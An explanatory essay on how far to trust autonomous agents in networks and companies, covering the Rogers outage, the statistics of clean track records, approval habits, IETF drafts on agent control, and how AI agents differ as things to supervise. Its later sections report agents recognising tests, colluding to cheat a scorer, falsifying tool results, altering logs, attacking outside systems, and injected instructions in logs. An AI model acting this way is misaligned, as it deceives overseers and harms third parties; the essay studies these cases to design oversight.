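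The core routers had no limit on how much routing information they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and crashed within minutes. (Optus's routers did have a limit, and 16 months later they disconnected when they reached it.) By 4:58 a.m., more than 12 million customers had lost service. Card payments and bank transfers failed at businesses across the country. Many customers couldn't reach 911, partly because the radio towers were still transmitting, which kept phones from looking for another network. The same thing happened at AT&T in 2024.

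Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Its management network ran over the core that had crashed and had no out-of-band access, so engineers had to travel to the equipment. At first they didn't have the routers' error logs. Many of them also relied on Rogers for their phones and home internet. Staff reached the operations centre just over two hours after the deletion, and the company took nearly five hours to start sending out competitors' SIM cards so that people at different sites could talk to each other.

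Engineers had also made several changes that night, two of which looked like possible causes. They first focused on the core routers, where the failure was visible, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. Xona Partners concludes that the missing information and the number of changes both contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

Once engineers found the cause, the recovery was orderly. Rogers had learned from its own outage in April 2021 to limit how quickly phones could register again, and it avoided the flood of registrations that AT&T later suffered. Services were largely back by 7 a.m. on 9 July.

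According to Xona Partners, the low rating went against industry practice, which is to treat any change to how BGP routes enter a core network as high risk and test it in a laboratory first. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. The new one takes the type of change into account and would have rated this one high. It also lowers a change's rating if the change has passed laboratory tests, whereas under the old process a low rating exempted a change from those tests.

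A test might not have caught the error, because a small laboratory network could have absorbed the flood of routes. The test would have needed routers carrying a realistic number of routes. Overload limits on the core routers would have protected the network more dependably, since they would have worked whatever risk rating Rogers gave the change.

### How much five successes prove

The algorithm was based on the sensible idea that a procedure that has worked before is more likely to work again than an untried one, but five successes are weak evidence.

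Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials don't affect each other. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five trials, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A process that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five trials about 5% of the time. One that fails 10% of the time would pass all five 59% of the time, so five clean phases would not be surprising.

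| Successes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. To show a failure rate below 1%, an operator needs 299 trials if all succeed, but 473 if one fails.

Deutsche Telekom's agent made just over 100 repairs in its first month. Geelen gives no success rate, but even if all of them worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

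If the company that lets an agent delete 20 disks a night saw no mistakes in 15 nights, or 300 deletions, it could be fairly confident that the agent gets no more than one deletion in 100 wrong. At 20 deletions a night, that could still mean one wrong deletion every five nights on average. To be as confident that the agent gets no more than one in 10,000 wrong, the company would need about 30,000 deletions without a mistake, which would take more than four years.

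All of this assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, which it didn't at Rogers. Nothing in the published report suggests that the first five phases removed a filter between BGP and the core, so the upgrade had no record for that kind of change. With no trials, a failure rate as high as 100% can't be ruled out. The five successes showed that the team could plan a change and carry it out in the maintenance window, but that had little to do with what went wrong.

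The agent's record has the same weakness. Three hundred correct deletions of old test disks reveal almost nothing about how it would treat a disk with customers' invoices on it. If the supplier replaces the underlying model after the 200th deletion, the company has to decide how much of the record still counts, and there is no formula for that. (I would count it as a reason to expect the new model to cope, and start the numbers again.)

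A clean record may also contain failures that nobody has noticed. Rogers's record of an earlier change, "Completed – No Issues", was presumably accurate. But if an agent wrongly deletes a disk that its owner checks once a quarter, the deletion counts as a success for up to three months. The company should therefore give owners time to complain before it adds a night's deletions to the record.

### What approval asks of people

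Approval by a senior engineer might not have prevented the Rogers outage either. An approver helps only by noticing something that the people or software behind the change missed, and this gets harder as automation improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The remaining work is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, because even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

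Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use, and an operator who only watches gets no practice. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine work. They also need time to understand what state the plant is in.

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have it. Networks are at a similar point now. The engineers who supervise Deutsche Telekom's agent at Carnival have handled earlier Carnivals themselves, but if the agent fails in 2035, the engineer on duty may never have done so.

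If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more facts than a person, or weigh them faster, nobody can verify those decisions in the time available. A human checker can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the deletion of one filter among hundreds of lines of configuration probably looked acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was too dangerous, train on a simulator. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice from real faults.

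### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

Data on AI agents now show the behaviour Bainbridge described. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of what the agent proposes is harmless, so this high rate could be appropriate. But in an experiment the company ran, paid participants refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

Suppose one in every 100 actions an agent proposes is a harmful deletion. An approver who refuses 13.6% of the harmful deletions would reduce the number carried out to about one in every 116 proposed actions. That is very little protection for interrupting somebody 100 times.

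In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people's habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

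Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible and fairly encouraging, but there are other explanations. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. Someone may interrupt because the agent is slow or because they changed their mind.

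The study found that Claude Code also stops by itself, and that on the most complex tasks it paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where the agent was confident enough to delete the database.

Among companies that build their own agents with Anthropic's models, about 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Both estimates are rough because a language model made them from records that show only part of each company's system. If the second estimate is close, though, a company could require a person's approval for every irreversible action and still let more than 99% of actions proceed without it. A company that now requires approval for every action would need only about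 one approval for every 125 it requests today, so its approvers could consider each one more carefully.

All these figures predate Anthropic making an automatic monitor the default in Claude Code, which has presumably reduced the number of requests people see.

### Permission by possible damage and by record

A company deciding what its storage agent may do alone can use the record to estimate how often the agent fails, and the type of action to judge how bad a failure would be.

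Suppose the company is 95% confident that the agent gets at most one deletion in 100 wrong. If a wrong deletion means restoring a disk from backup, at a cost of €50 in staff time, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per deletion. If the disk holds the only copy of data worth €2 million, the same failure rate gives an expected loss of up to €20,000. Reducing that to 50 cents would require a failure rate of at most one in four million, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 12 million deletions of such disks without an error. No company will ever have such a record, so past performance should never be enough to remove approval for the most damaging actions.

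For cheap and reversible actions, the record is much more useful. A few hundred trials are easy to collect and the mistakes along the way are affordable. The company might set its rules like this:

| Action | Worst likely result | Permission at the start | What a clean record can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List disks and when people last read them | A misleading list | No approval | Nothing to change |
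| Move an unread disk to slow storage | Somebody waits a few hours for a file | No approval, up to 20 a night | The nightly limit |
| Delete a disk that has a tested copy elsewhere | A day's work to restore it | A person approves each night's list | Approval, after 300 clean deletions |
| Delete an only copy, or shorten how long backups last | Permanent loss | A person approves each disk | Nothing |

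A track record earned in one row shouldn't count in another. TM Forum's scenarios follow the same principle, and it would be a good habit for companies that buy agents. A supervisor can check a specific statement such as "This agent may move unread disks in the test account", but "This agent is trusted" is as vague as "This network is Level 4".

Rules based on the type of action require somebody to sort the actions, and the description that comes with a request is a poor guide. Rogers's engineers thought of deleting the filter as tidying up, and an agent deleting unused disks could describe its work in the same way. The storage service should classify each request by what it can check itself, such as whether a tested copy exists, and treat anything it can't classify as dangerous. For an agent that writes letters or negotiates with suppliers, no inventory can show which actions are dangerous,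 so the company has to rely on cruder limits, such as the sum of money involved.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. If an agent moves 20 disks to slow storage every night, it moves 600 in a month, and a department may find that its whole archive takes hours to open. A limit on the total number of disks moved would prevent this, but requiring approval for each move would not, because each move looks fine on its own.

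The most common mistake will probably be putting too much in the bottom row, because calling everything critical feels safe and nobody gets blamed for an extra approval. But an approver with 200 requests a day will soon treat them as the participants in Anthropic's experiment did. The company should give its approvers few enough requests that they can check what is on the disk and phone the owner.

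The company can also test whether its approvers catch dangerous requests. Airports test their security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Similarly, the company could occasionally send approvers a fake request to delete the only copy of some data, with the deletion itself disabled. If they approve it, the row marked "a person approves each disk" offers much less protection than it seemed to. These tests also give approvers practice. They could also restore a disk by hand every month or so, to prepare for having to do it in an emergency.

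## Rules network engineers have written for AI agents

Some operators already have to decide how far to trust AI agents, because they have put language models inside the control loops that run their networks. In *Autonomous networks are one thing* (November 2026), Pearce asked how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove that the agent stayed within its limits. Some network engineers have proposed a short, fixed list of permitted actions, while others want better ways to watch and interrupt agents.

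### Agents already at work

Meta's teams build network agents on a framework called Confucius. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* that it had been running for two years and supported more than 60 applications. A language model turns an engineer's request into a workflow, a set of steps with arrows from each step to the ones that depend on it. A request to take a router out of service might become four steps: list the traffic it carries, check that other routers have room for that traffic, move it, and confirm that none is left. The arrows never form a loop, so a workflow can't repeat forever, and software can examine the whole plan before it starts.

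The steps use procedures and tools that Meta's engineers already had. According to a survey of network automation by Zhang and colleagues, Confucius validates a workflow before any operation that could change the network. Two years of use is good evidence that engineers find Confucius helpful, but it doesn't show how often the model plans badly or how many bad plans the checks catch.

The cloud system that Malik describes has more autonomy, because it repairs familiar faults without human approval. Before each repair, software works out which customers a failed repair would harm, whether spare equipment could take the load, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the possible damage exceeds a limit, the software blocks the repair and calls an engineer.

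The system gains authority separately for each category of incident by doing well on measures such as unnecessary repairs, rollbacks and how often engineers overrule it. It automatically loses authority in a category if failures there pass a limit, and goes back to giving advice if failures rise in every category. Rogers's algorithm also relaxed its checks after successes, but it used the success of five phases of an upgrade to justify relaxing checks on the sixth, which involved a different kind of change.

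Malik reports that no unnecessary repair affected customers and that no repair spread further than the software had predicted. Malik doesn't say how many repairs the system made, though, and this record would be impressive over tens of thousands of repairs but weak over fifty.

Many agents in production only diagnose. Alibaba Cloud's BiAn ranks the devices most likely to have caused a failure and explains the ranking, and engineers do the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 17 months of real cases in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* and found it 9.2% more accurate than the baseline. Meta expects agents to take on more. @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026), the programme for an August conference, lists a Meta talk about agents that could eventually design a whole data-centre network. The listing calls validation the hardest remaining problem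 and describes engineers moving from writing designs to approving them.

### Separating the proposal from the change

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet justify giving language-model agents direct authority over a network from start to finish. They propose dividing the work at the point where a proposal becomes a change. The model reads logs, tickets and configurations, and writes a proposal that people and software can inspect, such as new settings with a plan for installing them. The proposal then enters a path that the model doesn't control:

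1. Software checks the proposal's format and tests it against the operator's policies, sometimes on a digital twin. A proposal that fails goes back to the model with the reasons.
2. A person or an established approval process decides whether to apply it. Zhang and colleagues call this power commit authority.
3. The operator's existing controllers install the change, in stages where appropriate, monitor the results and undo it if necessary.
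4. The system stores a record that connects the original request to the evidence, the checks, the approval and the outcome.

The authority to commit changes can belong to software instead of a person. In Malik's system, fixed checks and an authorisation program let routine repairs through, but the model can't approve its own plan. The architecture therefore lets each operator choose how strict the approval should be.

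A proposal can go out of date before it is carried out. Zhang and colleagues want each proposal to state the information it relies on, the equipment it will affect, the result it should produce and the conditions for undoing it. If a plan to move traffic states that it relies on a spare link, and somebody disconnects that link before the plan is carried out, software can reject the plan. Evidence that an agent is trustworthy can also go out of date, so an operator that replaces the agent's model or edits its instructions may have to repeat earlier tests.

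Language models are also too slow and unpredictable for some jobs, such as switching to a backup route within milliseconds. Those jobs should stay with conventional software, because engineers can guarantee its timing. In the most cautious designs, the model only writes down goals and limits, and a solver or controller works out the network change. Most of this work is still at the stage of research prototypes or benchmarks.

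### A fixed catalogue of repairs

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes detailed rules for handling an AI model's suggestions before they reach a router. Smith and Pai both work for Arrcus, a supplier of network software. In their draft, the agent is a program with access to one router. It measures the router, asks an outside language model for advice when something looks wrong, and checks the advice against the rules. The model can't send commands to the router.

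The central rule limits the agent to a catalogue of repairs that developers write in advance. The catalogue might include clearing a counter, restarting a BGP session, switching a link on or off, and changing a link's cost. The operator chooses which of these the agent may use, and the agent discards any other suggestion. A newly installed agent can't repair anything until the operator both enables repairs and turns off its rehearsal mode. The agent must not change the catalogue, its own settings or its safety rules. Malik's scheme, by contrast, has a top level at which an agent may refine its own procedures.

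Suppose a dirty connector corrupts 2% of the packets on the link from router A to router B. The routers use OSPF, which sends traffic along the path with the lowest total cost, so raising a link's cost pushes traffic elsewhere. The operator has let the agent on router A change link costs without approval, which the default settings don't allow.

| Step | What happens on router A | Rule that applies |
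|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent notices the damaged packets | It may make repairs only if it can take measurements, keep records, consult the model and notify staff |
| 2 | It finds no critical alarms about routing | If it found two or more at once, it would only monitor |
| 3 | The model suggests deleting the link's configuration and entering it again | The agent discards this because the catalogue doesn't contain it |
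| 4 | The model suggests raising the link's cost from 10 to 1,000 | The catalogue and the operator's list both allow this, for one link at a time and values up to 65,534 |
| 5 | The agent records the current cost | If it couldn't, it would have to leave the link alone |
| 6 | It raises the cost | It may make five repairs an hour, and three a day to the same link |
| 7 | It measures the link again | It can't use stored readings, and it must switch off the five-minute pause that normally suppresses repeated alarms |
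| 8 | The link still damages 2% of packets, so the agent restores the cost to 10 and calls an engineer | It can't try the same repair again unless an engineer allows it or the fault clears and returns |

The agent followed every rule, but its rollback in step 8 left customers worse off. Raising the routing metric had moved their traffic off the damaged link, and the rollback moved the traffic back. Smith and Pai require the agent to check the condition of whatever it changed, and the connector was as dirty as before.

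If the agent had counted damaged packets instead of measuring their share, the count would have fallen along with the traffic. The agent would then have recorded a success even if the diverted traffic was overloading a link on another router, which it can't see. Testing whether customers' packets arrived would have been more useful in both cases.

The rule in step 2 keeps the agent from interfering while routers are finding new paths. The rule is sensible, but a single cut cable could trigger it by ending both a BGP session and a separate test that monitors the link. Operators can adjust the threshold.

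Management access has the strictest protection. The agent may not touch any interface whose name contains "mgmt" or starts with "lo", or anything else the operator has listed. It also may not change any setting that could affect engineers' ability to reach the router. These rules are easy to follow in a data centre with a separate management network. Where management and customer traffic share links, changing the routing metric of almost any link could affect management traffic. An agent that applied the second rule literally could do very little on such a network, but an agent that checked only interface names could disrupt engineers' access without detecting the risk.

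If the agent can't send a message to staff through any channel, it stops making repairs and only monitors. A fault may then last longer, but Smith and Pai consider that safer than a repair nobody knows about. But a working log server counts as a channel, so the agent can still make repairs while all the staff are asleep.

Automatic rollback helps with only some repairs. A restarted session or a cleared counter has no earlier state worth restoring, and changing a link's cost normally needs approval. Among Smith and Pai's examples of low- and medium-risk repairs, only switching a link on or off is easy to reverse.

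The limits also apply to each agent separately, and Smith and Pai set none for the network as a whole. With an agent on each of 1,000 routers, a limit of five repairs an hour allows 5,000 an hour across the network. If all the agents consult the same model, they could make the same mistake at the same time.

These rules ban changes to route filters. They would have prevented an agent from causing the Rogers outage by removing a filter, but they would also have prevented it from putting the filter back.

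### Tests of individual rules

Smith and Pai write that their ideas come from running such systems on production networks, but they give no results. Other researchers have tested similar rules.

Two of the survey's authors also worked on EvidenceNet, a system for agents that can't see other routers. Zhang, Huang and Qiu ran it on small networks of virtual routers, with one agent for each router (*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, 2026). EvidenceNet starts with a list of the measurements needed to show that the goal has been met, and the router each must come from. Every successful change invalidates all earlier measurements. The agents can't declare the job finished until every required measurement is current and passes its check.

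The agents achieved the goal in 32 of 45 runs, and EvidenceNet judged all 45 correctly. The researchers then tested EvidenceNet on 27 sets of measurements that looked right but were unusable because they came from the wrong router, belonged to another request or predated a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed checks rejected them all. The network was broken in only nine of these cases. In the other 18, EvidenceNet did not confirm that a working network was working because the proof was invalid. This mistake causes delay but is safer than confirming a broken network.

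Two language models, used as an extra check, each accepted all 24 sets of measurements they reviewed, although every set contained a planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Simple rules caught every defect, but the researchers had written those rules for exactly the four types they planted. Malik's system requires several runs of a model to agree on critical decisions, but this result shows that models can agree and still be wrong.

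The researchers also planted three faults, each on one router, and tested each fault three times. The agents repaired the network in all nine runs, but every time they sent commands to all three routers, which Smith and Pai's limit of one target per repair would have forbidden.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a test of a closed list of actions in security operations, where software responds to signs of an attack. Attackers can hide instructions in log entries that a language model reads. In a test with 200 such attacks, screening software raised the detection rate from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly flagged one harmless log line in 1,000. The closed list matters because the screening still missed 11 attacks. In a live test, the list limited what the model could request when its aim drifted, and a separate check blocked requests with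 imprecise targets. The screening was too slow to control repairs in real time, so the system works with a delay or a person's approval.

### The case for interrupting agents

In *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) are much less confident in fixed limits. The five authors work for Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Telefónica. They write that "Agent behavior cannot be reliably constrained using predefined, deterministic rules", because an agent can pursue a goal in ways that nobody foresaw.

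Network engineers' criticism of existing safeguards is mostly convincing. Many safeguards check the text that enters or leaves a model, but the damage happens when a tool acts on a live system. They usually check one step at a time, so they miss the harm that individually harmless steps can cause together. Fixed permissions also tend to be too narrow for unusual tasks or too broad for ordinary ones.

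The argument is weaker against a catalogue like Smith and Pai's. An agent that can only change one link's cost within a set range can't delete the router's configuration, whatever its reasoning. But a catalogue can't rule out harmful combinations of permitted actions, like those that kept 30 phones moving between cells.

Wu and colleagues' main complaint is that today's controls usually offer a choice between letting an agent run and killing it. Killing it can lose the record of what it was doing, which makes recovery harder. A companion draft, *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), calls for a common interface to agents from different suppliers. Through this interface, a supervisor could pause an agent without losing its work, stop it even if the model no longer responds, or undo one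 step, a whole task or several related tasks. The supervisor could also correct the agent by clarifying the goal, adding a limit, supplying missing facts or editing the changes it was about to make.

Ma and colleagues' scheme would allow a better repair on router A. An agent could move traffic off the damaged link and keep it off until a technician had cleaned the connector. If the diverted traffic began overloading another router, a supervisor that could see both routers could pause the agent, tell it about the problem and let it choose another path. Smith and Pai ban repairs in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as draining a link, modifying it and restoring its traffic. Their ban would rule out some of what operators do today, since Malik's system and Confucius already carry out procedures with several steps.

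But a supervisor might not interrupt until the damage has begun. Wu and colleagues argue that people can't follow agents at machine speed, so software would have to decide when to step in. That software needs either rules written in advance or another model's judgement. The rules could miss unforeseen behaviour, which is the weakness Wu and colleagues find in fixed limits, and the models in the EvidenceNet test missed every planted defect.

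Ma and colleagues also want a record of each agent's reasoning and confidence. This could help engineers investigate a failure, but it is a doubtful basis for deciding when to interrupt an agent, because Anthropic's monitor caught more overreach when it wasn't given the agent's own messages.

The two sides are closer in practice than Wu and colleagues' wording suggests. Ma and colleagues keep many fixed limits, including which settings an agent may read or change, when it may work and which operations need approval. A supervisor could tighten these during an incident, for example by making an agent's access read-only. Smith and Pai require separate controls for stopping an agent and for pausing its repairs. An operator could use their catalogue for agents that make routine repairs and supervise more closely the few that need more freedom.

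### Drafts without official standing

These proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and none is a standard. Smith and Pai's draft has two different expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026. Both have passed, and the IETF lists only the original version.

Wu and colleagues' draft expires in January 2027. The companion draft already has a second version, Ma (2026), but it still doesn't define a protocol, so suppliers can't yet build compatible products from it. If China Mobile and Telefónica bought agents from several suppliers, a shared protocol would let them stop any of those agents in the same way.

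The IETF hasn't settled on either approach. Another July draft, listed under IETF (2026), limits language-model agents to supporting decisions and keeps a person in the loop. In March, Zhenqiang, Daniel and Qin invited operators and suppliers to a side meeting to discuss, among other things, which parts of this work might belong at the IETF.

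## Where AI agents differ from networks as things to supervise

An AI agent can take its supervisor into account, because language models learn from text about tests, audits and monitoring software. A router with a faulty port may report nonsense, but it doesn't adjust its readings to what an engineer expects to see. Agents also often have goals that nobody can measure and tools that can do almost anything, and a company's hundred agents often all run on the same model. Each of these differences undermines some network management practices, though network engineers have faced versions of most of these problems.

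### Recognising a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Models and people both did better on records of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they may well recognise tests more often.

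This matters if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the company with the unused storage tests its agent on 300 simulated deletions and finds no mistakes. That would normally show a failure rate of no more than 1%. But if the agent recognises nine tests in ten and takes extra care in those, only about 30 of the tests reveal how it normally works, and the company can't tell which. Thirty tests without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

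The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem while investigating an incident of its own. In July 2026 it ran hacking exercises with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm from any of the actions.

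In October, AISI published the results of replaying that scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The replays don't show whether these models behave better in general or only in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same uncertainty among its limitations, since the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

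Networks have a mild version of this problem. An internet provider can prioritize traffic from a well-known speed test and score well while everything else is slow. Netflix's test, Fast.com, downloads from the servers that deliver its films, so a provider can't easily speed up the test without speeding up the films.

The storage company could similarly inspect real work by holding every deletion list for a day and checking a random sample against the inventory. Recognising tests won't help the agent if any real list may be checked. This works for routine jobs, but the company can't responsibly find out whether the agent would steal customer data by waiting until it has a real chance to do so.

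### Misreporting what happened

An agent may also falsify the record that its supervisor reads. This happened in July 2026 during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

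About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that agents had deliberately falsified tool results in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified results the investigators saw were trial runs that a reader could easily spot.

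Most of this deception targeted the automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would fail them if it detected obvious cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company with hundreds of agents has to rely on automatic monitors, and an agent might treat those the way it treated the scorer.

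The agents also altered some activity logs they could reach. OpenAI's transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators found no successful changes to it. But their data covered only 7 to 13 July, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. Still, the finding supports network engineers' existing habit of storing logs on a machine that the monitored equipment can't alter.

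Ordinary network measurements exposed the British incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July. That evidence didn't depend on the agents' account of their work.

### Signed routes and second measurements

Network engineers can't assume that every component's reports are accurate either. In 2024, US agencies reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecom companies. A hacked router can copy traffic to an outsider while reporting normal operation.

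Routers can also spread false routes, because BGP by itself gives them no way to check an announcement. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route for some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread to other countries, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

Signed routes protect against this. The holder of a prefix publishes a cryptographically signed statement of which autonomous system may announce it. Networks that check these statements reject announcements that contradict them. Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have contradicted such a statement.

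But the signature covers only the origin of a route. A hostile network can invent a path that ends at the rightful origin, and the announcement will pass. A leak like the one from Cloudflare's Miami router can pass too, if the leaked routes still list their true origins. Similarly, requiring a signed order for every deletion from a storage service would stop one agent from posing as another, but the signature wouldn't show that the deletion was sensible or that the agent's report about it was true.

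Engineers catch false reports by comparing measurements from separate places. If router A reports sending a million packets to router B, and B reports receiving 900,000, the link is losing packets or one of the counts is wrong. A test from a third location may show which. The method works equally well on an agent's claim, as long as the claim is about something the supervisor can count, such as disks.

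### Four components and one liar

Sometimes components have to agree on an action with no trusted supervisor to settle disputes. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that if messages carry no signatures and up to f components may send false messages, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, or four when f is 1.

Suppose four controllers must agree on whether to keep or withdraw a route. One of them, the leader, sends an order to the other three, A, B and C. Each of these three forwards the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it now has.

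| Liar | Versions A has | Versions B has | Versions C has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, after the leader orders "keep" | Keep, keep, withdraw | Keep, keep, withdraw | Irrelevant | A and B keep the route |
| The leader, who tells A and B "keep" and C "withdraw" | Keep, keep, withdraw | Keep, keep, withdraw | Withdraw, keep, keep | All three keep the route |

The honest controllers agree in both cases, and they follow the leader's order if the leader is honest. A group of three can't guarantee this. If A receives "keep" from the leader and "withdraw" from B, either of them could be lying, and A has no third message to break the tie.

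Counting gives the same rule for groups that can't tell a slow member from a silent one. A group of n can't wait for all n answers, because f liars might never reply, so it has to act on n − f. The missing answers may come from slow but honest members, in which case f of the answers received could still be lies. That leaves n − 2f honest ones, which outnumber the lies only if

n − 2f > f, or n > 3f

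With four members and one liar, the group acts on three answers, and at least two of them are honest.

A supervisor that can count the votes itself needs fewer checkers. If three checkers each report whether a disk is in use, and at most one gives a false report, the majority is right.

All these rules assume a limit on how many members fail at once. Suppose each of the four controllers fails in 1% of decisions. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about 0.06% of decisions. If all four contain the same bug and always fail together, the figure is 1%, so the group is no more reliable than a single controller. Even if only one in ten of each controller's failures is shared by all four, the figure rises from 0.06% to about 0.15%, and shared failures account for two thirds of that.

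### Copies that fail together

Two agents built on the same model resemble network controllers with the same bug. Their shared training gives them many of the same gaps, so a request that misleads one will often mislead the other.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that shows how specific these gaps can be. The team took models fixated on either Italian food or military submarines and trained an activation oracle from each. Activation oracles are checkers that answer questions about what is going on inside another model. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. Tests on 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern.

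Buying the checker from another company may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Copies can also cooperate. In the OpenAI evaluation, one unreleased model accounted for most of the activity in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. The 3f + 1 rule tolerates liars who conspire, but only f of them. With 700 conspirators, it would require at least 1,401 honest agents to outvote them.

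This makes it harder to interpret reviews by a company's own model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a batch of relevant records. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, and the missing batch contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found no further case of similar severity.

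No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so using Claude to search them was reasonable. But if Claude tends to treat some kind of its own bad behaviour as acceptable, it may have done the same when reading the transcripts. The search would be more convincing if people, or a differently built detector, had also checked a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared. For the storage agent, an inventory lookup is a better second check than another copy of the agent, because the lookup is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

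### Goals without a measurement

A network operator can require a delay below 20 milliseconds and then measure the delay, but nobody can measure in the same way whether an AI agent's summary is fair or its advice to a customer is good.

Network engineers have had to deal with subjective goals too. To find out whether telephone calls sounded good, they asked panels of listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5. They then built software that estimates the average rating from measurements such as delay and lost packets, so operators can now track call quality without listeners.

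The estimate is useful partly because the equipment doesn't try to raise it, as an agent may. The score in OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, but agents spent days trying to trick the scorer. Similarly, if a company rates a support agent by the number of complaints it closes, the agent may close complaints without solving them. At the stadium, the operator could fix a similar problem by adding a speed target for the spectators, but there is no such target for "treat the customer well".

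People can still judge a sample of the work. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 summaries a month and 5% of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who reads 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad summary. The company should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so the agent can't put extra effort into only the summaries that will be reviewed.

Checking an agent's summary takes more work than reading a delay figure, and the reviewer has to be able to recognise a bad one. A reviewer who hasn't read the original document may miss an important omission. As agents take on harder work, companies will have fewer people who can judge it.

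### Actions that nobody can list

Smith and Pai's catalogue of repairs works because a router has a limited set of settings, whereas an agent with a command line can write new programs that no catalogue or formal check fully covers.

Wu and colleagues add that agents may reach equipment through connections that were not designed for network automation. Agents may also delegate work to other agents, whose identities and permissions can change while they run. After a failure, the paper says, engineers may struggle to tell whether the original agent, one of its helpers or the underlying model caused it.

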